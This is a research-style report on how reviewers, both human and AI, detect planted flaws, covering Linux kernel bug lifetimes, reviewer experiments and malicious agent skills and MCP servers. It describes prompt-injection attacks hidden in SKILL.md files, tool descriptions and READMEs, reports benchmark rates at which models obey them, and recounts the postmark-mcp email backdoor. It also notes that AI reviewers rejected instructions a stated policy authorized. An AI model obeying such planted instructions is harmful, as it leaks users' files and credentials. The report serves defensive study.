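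The choice of fixes to study also affects the measured lifetime. Qu's first sample, of bugs fixed in 2025, had an average lifetime of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 for the full history. Qu thinks very old bugs inflated the higher figure. The lower figure is also biased, because git's record starts in 2005 and nobody could trace a bug fixed in 2010 back more than five years.

### What AI-assisted auditing changed in 2026

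Many more of the old flaws were discovered in 2026. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, used Anthropic's Claude to analyze the kernel's history up to November and found that the rate of fixes rose sharply as AI tools came into wide use. From 2019 to 2025, the rate at which code of a given age needed fixing barely changed. By the third quarter of 2026, code more than six months old was being fixed at about three times the earlier rate, after adjusting for more complete record-keeping. The increase was greatest in the oldest code and occurred even in the parts of the kernel that people had examined most.

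Developers fixed about 3,000 recorded kernel vulnerabilities a year in 2024 and 2025, then 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026, although they had not been writing noticeably more code. The median age of a vulnerability when it was fixed rose from 3.1–3.4 years to 4.9 years. The share more than ten years old rose from about 16% to 25%, or from about 500 vulnerabilities a year to roughly 2,000 in 2026.

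Those flaws were already in the kernel, but the earlier lifetime studies could not count them. The 2026 figures show the bias from the ten-flaw example in real data, since the measured lifetime rose by nearly half when people searched better. The new median is probably too low as well, because Beale expects there are "certainly plenty more to find".

Alexopoulos and colleagues had predicted such a pattern for an earlier technology, fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. They expected lifetimes to rise while fuzzers found old flaws, then fall as fuzzers caught new ones early. They found neither the rise nor the fall in the kernel's memory-related vulnerabilities. Lifetimes have now risen with AI tools. They may fall later, but Beale thinks it will take another six to nine months of data to see the trend.

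Faster discovery also means more work for maintainers. Beale counts only completed fixes, so the number of reports reaching maintainers may have risen even more. In the kernel, Beale also counts about 76 follow-up repairs within two years for every 1,000 fixes. Line for line, a fix is slightly more likely to need correcting than ordinary code, even though its author was addressing a known problem. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) describes a spelling error in a kernel security fix that went uncorrected for 1,564 days and caused a second vulnerability. Under Beale's model, total demand for repairs would be about two and a half times its historical level if the 2026 pace continues.

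### From accidental flaws to planted ones

GitHub uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor disguised as an ordinary bug. The lifetimes of accidental flaws are a reasonable guide to how long bugdoors last, because reviewers who take years to notice an accidental error have no obvious way to notice a deliberate copy of it sooner. Bugdoors may last even longer, since an attacker can choose where to put the flaw and what to make it look like.

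Other planted code is easier to notice. An accidental flaw can do nothing for a decade, but malicious code usually does something, such as sending out passwords, and a reader may ask why a calculator needs to contact an unknown server. There can also be signs outside the code. GitHub considers the most blatant one to be an attacker gaining the right to change a project's source, usually by taking over an account. Akhavani and colleagues found that 26% of 4,456 malicious packages had names closely resembling those of popular libraries, which a reviewer can spot without opening a file. The xz and event-stream backdoors lasted about five and seven weeks, far less than four years, though this comparison leaves out backdoors that nobody has found.

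The lifetime studies don't show which effect is stronger, because they mostly measure accidental flaws. Akhavani and colleagues excluded malicious packages from their lifespan figures, and the registries had already deleted those packages' source code. In GitHub's sample of 521 security advisories, 17% concerned deliberate malice, but these were mostly about packages that few people used and accounted for only 0.2% of the alerts developers received. Long lifetimes are therefore best documented in popular projects with many readers, while most known malicious packages had few users who could have noticed a problem.

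The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and a flaw in it may depend on how distant parts interact. A person can read a typical SKILL.md, the instruction file for a shared agent tool, in minutes. If kernel flaws last mainly because there is too much code to check, hidden instructions in shared agent tools should be easier to find, provided that someone opens the file.

Skills are also only about a year old, so no hidden instruction in one can yet have lasted four years. For this reason alone, any average lifetime that researchers calculate from the malicious skills found so far will be short. As with the 2026 study in the ten-flaw example, the cases that take longest to find will still be missing.

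## Experiments with reviewers looking for planted flaws

Researchers who plant the flaws can directly measure the share that reviewers find. Most of these experiments give developers ordinary code with vulnerabilities that look accidental. A few give people or AI models the kind of text that agents read.

### Developers reviewing ordinary code

In an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. No developer found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the better scores may partly reflect that those developers were readier to report anything doubtful.

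Those developers knew they were looking for security problems, but most people who review a code change have a broader job. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues therefore hid the purpose of their experiment from the reviewers. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an outsider run database commands by entering them as ordinary input. The other 66 got code that accepted a negative number of vacation days, so an employee could "buy" minus five days and receive money.

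In both versions, the programmer had failed to check an input. 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the textbook flaw, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the less familiar one, so the share who found the textbook flaw was about three times as high. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers as seven times more likely to find it, which matches the ratio of the odds. The odds are the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it, and 52/28 is 6.9 times 14/52.

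The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug. Of the 66 reviewers whose code contained the negative-number flaw, 37 found the bug, more than twice as many as found the flaw. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain why so few of them found the flaw.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. After that, 13 of the remaining 28 reviewers in the textbook group found it, but only 7 of 52 in the other group did. Sixty reviewers still missed the vulnerability. In eight of their explanations, they said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

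In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) told some reviewers from the start to look for security problems. The 150 participants read 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website, with two planted vulnerabilities. The code wrote email addresses and unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

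| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Each reviewer had two flaws to find. Reviewers without a prompt found 12% of them, and reviewers with one found 54%, about four and a half times the share. The published result that a prompt makes detection eight times more likely is again an odds ratio.

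The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one that pointed to both flaws. Unprompted reviewers who missed the logged passwords most often said they had been focusing on something other than security. Prompted reviewers who missed the outdated method mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. A prompt can correct the first problem but not the second. Two security engineers who tried the task while the researchers were designing it found both flaws.

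Both experiments used volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and only 165 of the 522 people who opened the second experiment completed it. Detection rates might be quite different among maintainers reviewing their own project. The effect of the prompt is more dependable than those rates because all four groups worked under the same artificial conditions.

Few reviewers seem to think about security unless prompted. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they look for in a review, and nine mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. Di Biase and colleagues, cited in Braz and colleagues (2021), found that about 1% of review comments in the Chromium browser project concerned possible security flaws. Someone who opens a skill's listing to see whether it can fill in PDF forms probably isn't thinking about security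 either.

### Deliberate flaws sent to Linux

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers using false identities sent Linux kernel developers a few patches, some deliberately flawed, to see whether review would stop them. The work caused a public dispute in 2021, and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated. The board found that none of the faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

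The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) agrees. It counts four patches, one of which was valid, and says that none got past review. The board's timeline, which Machek (2021) quotes on the kernel mailing list, lists five messages instead of four, all sent within 17 days.

Stopping all three faulty patches is a good result, but three is a very small sample. Reviewers who caught only 37% of such patches would still stop three in a row about one time in 20. A maintainer can also reject a faulty patch without suspecting malice. Rejecting it protects the kernel but leaves the attacker free to try again.

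The investigation also re-examined 435 earlier changes from the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o explained that reviewers kept the valid changes and reversed or repaired those they "found wanting". The original review had therefore let through some of the university's honest mistakes, although it stopped the deliberate ones. This can't show that reviewers are better at spotting malice, because it compares hundreds of honest patches with only three deliberate flaws.

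A patch enters the kernel only after a maintainer accepts it. The result is therefore encouraging for skills that people develop in a shared repository with active maintainers, but it provides little evidence about skills that authors upload straight to a registry.

There are also unlikely to be many more experiments like this one. The researchers deceived the developers and used their time without consent, and the university apologized and called the project "ill-conceived". Most other evidence comes from volunteers who know they are in a study.

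### People reading text meant for agents

No published experiment appears to have asked people to search SKILL.md files for hidden instructions, although this would be the most direct test of whether community review can work for skills. The closest is a user study in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025). The researchers built a mock registry with descriptions, source code and setup instructions for 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious. They first asked 20 people, mostly researchers, developers and students, to choose servers for a travel-planning agent, without mentioning any danger.

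The 20 participants chose about three servers each, and 15 of them chose at least one malicious server. Someone picking three of the 13 servers at random would get at least one malicious server 71% of the time. The comparison is rough because some servers suited the task better than others, but participants seem to have avoided the malicious ones no better than chance.

The researchers then told participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked which ones. Eight participants identified none, and only one identified all four. Together they made 23 of 80 possible correct identifications, or 29%, while guessing four servers at random would average 31%. They may still have done better than guessing, because a participant who named only one server and was right was much more accurate than someone guessing four. A fair comparison would need the number of harmless servers they wrongly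 accused.

The average also combines two groups that differed greatly in skill. The six participants who worked in security made 13 of a possible 24 identifications (54%), whereas the other 14 made 10 of 56 (18%). The first figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six people, one of whom found nothing.

Most participants looked for danger in the source code, and fourteen relied mainly on reading it, concentrating on signs such as file access and outside connections. Even some with security or development experience showed little awareness that a tool description could contain an attack. One of the four servers represented a type of attack that reading the code would miss, because the malicious text is on an outside website.

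The participant who found all four was a developer with a security role and more than five years of experience. In the interview afterwards, the developer admitted to checking an agent's warnings only the first couple of times and then deciding to "just approve everything by default". A capable reviewer who catches an attack in a study may therefore still miss it in daily use.

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers who had not been warned about malicious instructions. The researchers planted instructions to leak private data in README files, the introductory documents that agents often read when installing software. They asked 15 people from a European university, mostly graduate students in technical subjects, to review three files each and mark any sentence that needed to be clarified, revised or removed.

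Nobody identified the planted instruction as suspicious in any of the 45 reviews. Participants criticized its grammar or phrasing in about 40% of the reviews, and in three they vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate. They had often noticed the right passage without recognizing what it was, as McVoy did in 2003 when an automatic check flagged the Linux backdoor.

Zero detections among 15 people is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 18%. The task also directed participants to look at clarity rather than security. Kao and colleagues chose it to imitate how developers usually read documentation, and they name a security-focused version as a next step. In the 2022 code experiment, prompting reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, but no one has tested whether it would do the same for written instructions.

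*Are You Sure?* (2026) is much larger, with 303 participants, but it tests whether people notice attacks while using agents for jobs such as handling mail or planning trips. It does not test whether they would catch malicious instructions by inspecting a package before use.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can check every package in a registry for security problems, so it avoids the inattention that hampered the human reviewers. Kao and colleagues gave six models a short prompt asking whether a README file was safe. GPT-4o and o3 flagged 90% of the files with a planted instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80%, and two others flagged 30%. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged none and was the only model to flag harmless files (10% of them). When the instruction was in a linked document instead of the README, no model flagged more than 30%.

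These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt was deliberately minimal. Current models would probably score higher, since AI tools roughly tripled the rate of fixes in older kernel code in 2026. The wide spread also matters when choosing a reviewer, because two models that almost never flag a harmless file can differ enormously in how many harmful ones they catch.

Harmless skills may also request file access or outside connections, so a model that reads only the text can wrongly flag them as malicious. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a model judging skills by their content alone raised 21 false alarms. When it also had results from an automated code analysis and a trial run, it raised five, with 85% recall.

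*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, a tool that checks new changes and releases of ordinary software for backdoors. To limit false alarms, Lily reports a behavior only if it is both new to the program and atypical. A skill on its first upload has no earlier version, so all its behavior is new and only the second condition could filter out any of it.

People have judged whether real skills were malicious, but their judgments were used to measure the accuracy of software, not the reviewers' own. For *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), two reviewers examined skills that automated checks had flagged and agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms. The figures exclude the skills they disagreed about. One AI check, which read each skill in full, caught 81 of the 131 (62%). Another, which picked out the most suspicious passages and judged only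 those, caught 109 (83%).

Both percentages overstate recall because the sample includes only malicious skills that at least one check caught. Both checks caught 59 skills, the first alone caught 22, and the second alone caught 50, which accounts for all 131. The registry may well contain malicious skills that both checks missed.

### What twenty reviewers would find

Raymond's claim was about many reviewers, whereas most of these experiments measure one at a time. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. Each then has a 90% chance of missing it, and if their results are independent, the chance that 20 reviewers all miss it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. The chance that at least one finds it is

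1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

With 50 reviewers, the chance that at least one finds the flaw would be over 99%. Even poor reviewers can be very effective as a group, provided that one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely.

A shared blind spot breaks that condition. Suppose half of all flaws are of a kind that nobody in the group can recognize, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding any other flaw. The average reviewer still finds 10% of flaws, so a test of individuals would give the same result as before. But 20 reviewers together have only a 49% chance of finding a given flaw, and adding reviewers cannot raise it above 50%. The 2021 experiment gives a reason to expect blind spots, since 68% of the reviewers with the less familiar flaw missed it even after a warning.

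The calculation also assumes that all 20 people open the file. If only one user in 20 does, each user's chance of finding the flaw falls from 10% to 0.5%. Twenty users would then have about a 10% chance of finding it, and it would take about 420 users to get back to 88%. People may also look less because they expect someone else to. One reviewer in the 2022 experiment explained missing the outdated password method by saying "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

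A few reviewers prompted to look for security problems can be more likely to catch a flaw than a larger unprompted group. In the 2022 experiment, 3% of unprompted reviewers and 46% of those given a simple security prompt found the logged passwords. If reviewers were independent, 20 unprompted reviewers would have a 46% chance of catching the flaw, and five prompted reviewers would have a 96% chance. The estimate for the unprompted group is very rough because only one of its reviewers found the flaw, but the smaller group would still have the advantage if the true unprompted rate were twice as high.

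The two AI checks on real skills give an estimate of what independent reviewers miss. The second check caught 59 of the 81 malicious skills that the first caught, or 73%. If it also caught 73% of all malicious skills the pair could have found, its 109 catches imply a total of about 150, so both missed about 19. If the checks tend to miss the same kinds of skills, the true number is higher. They did differ in at least one way, since 45 of the 50 skills that only the second check caught contained malicious behavior that their authors had disguised.

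Evidence from real projects on whether more reviewers help is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite several studies that found a benefit and one that did not. In that study, Meneely and colleagues found that Chromium files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even after accounting for file size. This doesn't show that extra reviewers do harm, because risky code may attract more reviewers. Files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had worked on earlier security fixes, which fits the better results of the security specialists in the mock registry.

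More reviewers also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 independent reviewers has a 2% chance of reporting a harmless skill, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them will report it. In a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, the group would report 88 malicious skills and about 3,300 harmless ones. A moderator could require several reports before acting, but would then miss the many flaws that only one person noticed.

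In the mock registry, one of the 20 participants found all four malicious servers, but a moderator who waited for a majority to flag a server would have caught at most two. At most 12 participants correctly identified any malicious server, and they made only 23 correct identifications in total. A majority required at least 11 people to identify the same server, so no more than two servers could have reached it.

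## The argument that instructions in prose are harder to review than code

Reviewers did much better with a textbook flaw in code than with a malicious instruction in a README file, but those experiments were too different for a fair comparison. Researchers have also given several reasons why prose might be harder to review, and together they make the following argument:

1. A reviewer of code can search for a limited set of dangerous operations, but prose has no such set.
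2. The same sentence can be proper in one skill and harmful in another, so the reviewer must judge whether it serves the advertised task.
3. The reviewer may not see all the text that the model reads.
4. The effect of an instruction depends on the model and the software around it.
5. Sometimes the harm arises only when the text and a script work together.
6. Therefore, hidden instructions are harder to find than malicious code.

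### Open-ended wording, limited actions

A program affects a computer through particular calls, such as those that open a file or send data over the network, and a reviewer can search for them. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the code in skills, using keyword rules for 11 kinds of security-relevant behavior. A written request to send a file can be worded in any number of ways, which makes it harder to search for.

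Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, agree that nobody could list every possible instruction, but they argue that the security effects come down to a few operations. In their scanner, a language model rewrites each step in SKILL.md as short program-like statements for operations such as reading a file, running a command or installing a package. Fixed rules then trace where the data goes. To test the rewriting, they took one step from each of 400 randomly chosen ClawHub skills, and two people independently recorded what a correct version must contain. Five models each got 92.5% to 94.5% of the steps entirely right.

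This answers much of the first point, because an agent can do only a limited set of things to a user's machine, however its instructions are worded. But at 94% accuracy per step, a 20-step skill would have a 71% chance of at least one error if errors were independent, though many errors would not involve a dangerous step. The test steps also came from ordinary skills, whose authors mostly had nothing to disguise.

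Some harm involves none of the listed operations. An instruction that leads the agent to favor one product could look like ordinary guidance on writing an answer. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) classifies 19 of 76 attacks as attempts to bias or manipulate the agent's output. *The Devil Wears Markdown* cites a study in which skills got coding agents to recommend software packages the attacker had chosen. The claim that prose has no fixed set of dangerous operations is strongest for attacks like these.

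Searching code is also less decisive than the argument assumes. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 17,022 skills for terms related to passwords and access keys. The search found matches in the text of 4,127 skills and the code of 6,893, but closer analysis and test runs confirmed that 520 skills exposed credentials. Reviewers therefore still have most of the work to do after a keyword search, whether they are checking prose or code.

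### When the same sentence is proper or harmful

Suppose a skill for renewing library books tells the agent to ask for the user's library password. The request is legitimate because the agent needs the password to log in. The same sentence in a calculator skill would be alarming, because arithmetic doesn't require a password. A reviewer can't distinguish the two cases by wording alone and has to judge whether the request serves the skill's purpose.

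Most people could judge that case at once, but other cases depend on facts outside the package. Schmotz and colleagues wrote 41 instructions that could be proper or harmful depending on the policy of the organization using the agent. One, in a skill for making presentations, is to back up every edited file to an outside server. The agent should comply if the organization has approved the server, but not if it forbids such transfers. A volunteer reviewing the skill for a public registry can't tell, however carefully they read it, which policy will apply to the person who installs it.

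AI reviewers had trouble with such cases too. When Schmotz and colleagues asked models whether skills were safe, the models approved 88% to 99% of unaltered skills and rejected most skills with an added instruction. But most models still rejected the altered skills when a stated policy authorized the instruction. They seem to have judged the instruction by how suspicious it looked rather than by whether the user's organization allowed it.

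The purpose of code matters too, since a function that uploads a file belongs in a backup program but not in a calculator. But code usually specifies which file to send and where, or at least how to work these out, while a sentence can leave both to the agent's judgment. *Skill-Inject* gives the example of an instruction to share a summary with the team, which is harmless when the agent is editing internal documentation but could leak secrets when it is handling passwords.

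People can often agree on which behaviors a text calls for. In a study by He et al., two people labeled the security-relevant behaviors openly declared in 120 skills. They chose exactly the same broad categories for 90% of the skills and the same detailed labels for 78%. Deciding whether a skill should include those behaviors is a separate judgment that requires more than the text.

### What the person sees and what the model reads

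Code reviewers usually read the same source text that the computer will process, although the xz attacker got around this by putting different files in the release archive. Reviewers who read a skill's SKILL.md file on a web page can miss text that the model receives. The file is in Markdown, a plain-text format that websites convert into a formatted page, and the conversion can leave out parts of the file.

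In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added malicious text of this kind to a harmless code-formatting skill. Both models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, then proposed using sensitive tools that the user had not asked for. When they added a short warning to treat skills as untrusted, both models reported the hidden text instead of following it. The demonstration was small, with one request, two models and no human readers. It shows that the gap can matter, but not how often it causes reviewers to miss something.

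Comments in scripts create a similar problem for reviewers. Programmers can skip comments when checking what a program does because the computer ignores them, but an agent that opens the script reads them too. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* counts malicious instructions in comments as a form of attack.

With MCP servers, what the user sees depends on the client, the application that connects the model to the server. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard connected seven clients to a test server with four poisoned tools, whose descriptions contained malicious instructions (*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, 2026). The instructions were for the model to read private files, record the user's activity, display a deceptive link, or download and run a script. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers.

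| Client | Attacks blocked / partly blocked / not blocked | Checks descriptions when adding a tool | Shows the inputs to a tool | Warns about risks | Keeps an activity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Claude Code | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Cline | 3 / 0 / 1 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continue | 3 / 1 / 0 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
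| Gemini CLI | 3 / 1 / 0 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Langflow | 1 / 3 / 0 | No | Very little | Partly | No |
| Cursor | 0 / 0 / 4 | No | Very little | No | No |

Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and only Cline clearly showed users all of a tool's inputs. In Cursor, the user saw a request to add two numbers while the model read two private files and passed their contents to the tool.

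The clients fully blocked 16 of the 28 attacks, but often for reasons unrelated to what the user could see. Sometimes the model refused, and in Claude Code and Gemini CLI the deceptive link failed because those programs run in a text-only terminal. Huang and colleagues rated sandboxing, which confines a tool to an isolated part of the machine, from documentation rather than testing it. The clients have probably changed since 2025.

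This gap comes from how people have built these interfaces and isn't inherent to prose, so developers could close much of it. A registry can display the raw file or remove whatever the formatted page would hide, as *When Skills Lie* recommends, and a client can show each description in full.

### The same text can affect agents differently

An operating system can run a script, but a written instruction has an effect only if the agent follows it. Even with the same model, the result can depend on the client. In Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the private files, but Claude Code only partly blocked that attack.

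Three benchmarks measure how often models follow malicious instructions in tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, from 5.1% for Qwen3 14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. Most of the attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction, which protected the user but offers little reassurance.

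*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found an average rate of 20.2% for instructions in tool descriptions, with 0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 48.9% for GPT-5 and 66.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used only 32 test cases but ran each five times on eight models. The models' averages ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o.

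Several models appear in more than one benchmark:

| Model | *MCPTox* | *MCP Security Bench* | *When the Manual Lies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 2.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 52.5% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.8% with reasoning, 14.0% without | 1.0% | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without | – | 72.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | – | 89.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 66.9% | 89.7% |
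| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | – | 90.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's results differ by a factor of more than 20. This may be partly because *MCPTox* counted the tool calls a model requested, whereas the other two benchmarks checked for changes in a test environment. The wording and the tasks also differed. A single success rate therefore doesn't describe a model's vulnerability in general.

In all three benchmarks, more capable models were often more vulnerable because they were better at following instructions. *Skill-Inject*, which put the instructions in skills, tested somewhat newer models and found a less regular pattern. Without a policy, models carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the instructions that were acceptable in some contexts but not others. For plainly harmful instructions, the rate was 8.5% for Haiku 4.5, 15.9% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 and 68.3% for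 GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may behave quite differently.

This variation hardly matters to a reviewer who reads the text, because an instruction to steal a user's files is malicious whether agents follow it 3% or 62% of the time. It matters much more to a reviewer who tests the tool by running it. If an agent had a 2.6% chance of following the instruction on each run, the reviewer would need about 26 runs for an even chance of seeing it happen at least once. *The Devil Wears Markdown* warns that one uneventful run isn't enough to call a skill harmless, although trial runs improved its verdicts more than any other added evidence.

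### Text and scripts that are harmful together

Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations in which neither the instructions nor the script looks clearly malicious. SKILL.md has the agent run a backup script after each edit, which seems routine. The script uploads whatever file it receives to a fixed outside server, which could be legitimate in a skill that openly offers online backup. Only someone who reads both can see that the skill sends the user's presentations to a stranger.

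Zhao and colleagues tried seven other detection tools on this skill. Two that relied on fixed rules classified it as harmless, and three that used language models either missed it or gave results that changed with the model. The other two caught it but also reported some irrelevant evidence. The server's address contains "SkillJect," the name of a research project on attacks through skills, so the example may have come from researchers rather than a criminal.

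Chen and colleagues provide a larger sample. In 76.3% of the credential leaks they confirmed, a reviewer had to analyze the text and the code together to detect the problem, while only 3.1% involved text alone. But 84% of the 520 affected skills leaked credentials through carelessness rather than malice, so these percentages describe how credentials leak more than how attackers hide instructions.

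A reader who opens only SKILL.md can also miss some of what the code does. Among 4,556 skills with code, He and colleagues confirmed that 9.4% did something relevant to security that SKILL.md didn't mention. In another 24.3%, the text was less detailed than the code. The researchers didn't judge intent, so these figures don't measure malice either.

The problem can't arise in a skill without code. He and colleagues started with 11,049 skills and dropped 6,493 of them, or 59%, because those skills had no files in the four programming languages under study. Some of the dropped skills may have contained other kinds of script, but a person who can't program may still be able to review many skills in full.

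### Objections

Far more people can read prose than code, which is an advantage for review. SKILL.md is also usually short, and in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues found that it contained most of the problems in malicious skills. *When Skills Lie* assumes that users can easily discover ordinary malicious instructions but does not test this, and the README experiment suggests otherwise. Readers can understand every word of a backup instruction and still think it belongs there.

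An instruction must also be clear enough for a model to obey, which limits how obscure an attacker can make it. In *When the Manual Lies*, Qwen3 32B sometimes did no harm because it couldn't follow the more complicated instructions. *MCPTox* took malicious instructions that another benchmark had placed in tools' results and moved them to tool descriptions, where they worked at most 0.1% of the time. However, an instruction only has to be clear about what the agent should do. It can give a false reason for the action, and a plausible reason may satisfy both the model and the reviewer.

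There is little evidence that disguising a malicious instruction makes it much less reliable, so attackers may not have to choose between fooling reviewers and controlling agents. In *MCPTox*, adding the conspicuous commands typical of prompt injection raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points, so an attacker loses little by omitting them. In one *Skill-Inject* comparison, models followed about 54% of the plausible instructions in SKILL.md and about the same share of the plainly harmful ones. MalSkillBench, a benchmark of malicious skills, found that instruction attacks work less reliably than code attacks, but low reliability protects individual users better than it protects a community. An instruction that worked one time in ten would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent uses.

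The same *Skill-Inject* comparison gives a reason to worry more about code. When the researchers moved the harmful part into a script, the success rate rose to 72% for plausible attacks and 63% for plainly harmful ones. Models often ran the script without checking it. To the extent that the agent is the last reviewer, it stopped harmful prose more often than harmful code.

AI models can also read far more skills than volunteers can. Zhao and colleagues used theirs to narrow 66,157 ClawHub skills to 2,473 candidates, and people then confirmed 627 as malicious. *SkillScreen* (2026) also scores each skill's text and sends high-scoring skills to human reviewers, but it can't detect behavior that exists only in bundled code. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that trained detectors flagged too many harmless skills from unfamiliar sources, while existing scanners avoided false alarms largely by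 missing more malicious skills.

Plausible wording can fool automated filters too. *When the Manual Lies* tested a filter meant to block malicious text and found that it lowered the attack rate on GPT-4o only from 99.7% to 84.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose slightly, from 98.0% to 99.8%. According to the paper, this happened because the filter looked for open malice, whereas the instructions were written as technical requirements of the tool.

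### Which steps survive

The strongest reason prose instructions are harder to review than code is that reviewers must judge their purpose. More readers or faster ones can't settle whether a backup is proper if the answer depends on a user's own rules. Skills that contain both text and code are also harder to review because the two must be read together, but a reviewer can overcome this by examining the whole package.

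People and models see different things in current software, which is a serious problem, though developers can largely fix it. Differences between models make trial runs less informative, but they don't stop reviewers from reading the instructions. The weakest step in the argument is that prose has no fixed set of dangerous operations to check for, since this mainly helps instructions that distort an agent's advice escape detection.

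The claim that prose is harder to review than code is too broad. A request for a password in a calculator skill is probably easier to spot than a few malicious lines in a long program, and more people can spot it. Prose is harder to review when an instruction plausibly fits the skill's purpose, because a reviewer can understand it perfectly and still not know whether it is malicious.

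## Incident reports on malicious agent tools

Attackers have used both code and prose against people who install agent tools. Security researchers have published accounts of three such attacks: a counterfeit email server in September 2025, a malware campaign on ClawHub in early 2026, and a family of cloned skills on the directory skills.sh in July 2026.

The usage figures in these accounts are registry counts of downloads or installs. None of the accounts gives a number of confirmed victims, meaning people known to have lost data or control of a machine. A download is one transfer of a package from a registry, and researchers and automated systems make many of them. An install means that someone added the tool to an agent, but one person can install it several times.

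| | Counterfeit Postmark server | ClawHub campaign | Cloned Paperclip skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| First available | 15 September 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 5 July 2026 |
| Malicious from | 17 September | Apparently from publication | 11 July |
| Discovered | By 25 September | By 2 February | 1 August |
| Removed | By 25 September, by its publisher | Partly by 3 February, the rest later removed or labeled | 2 August |
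| Public count | 1,643 downloads | 7,743 downloads of one skill | 1.7 million installs, including repeats |
| Confirmed victims | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Harmful part | Code | Mostly prose | Prose and code |

### The counterfeit Postmark server

Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, offered an MCP server on GitHub so that agents could send messages through it. On 15 September 2025, a developer using the name phanpak published a copy of this server on npm as postmark-mcp. The first versions worked normally. According to The Hacker News (2025), version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer.

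The harmful part of postmark-mcp was entirely in its code, in a line that added a blind copy to emails. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) identifies that line as the only notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. The tool's description for the model didn't mention the blind copy, so reading it would not have helped. A programmer who opened the code would have seen an unfamiliar email address written out in full.

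Koi, a security company, reports that its monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behavior had changed, and that its researchers then examined the code. They contacted the developer, who deleted the package without answering. Koi also reported it to npm. The package was gone by 25 September, so the malicious code was available for about eight days at most. If Koi's software caught the change immediately, as the company says, most of those days may have passed after the first alert.

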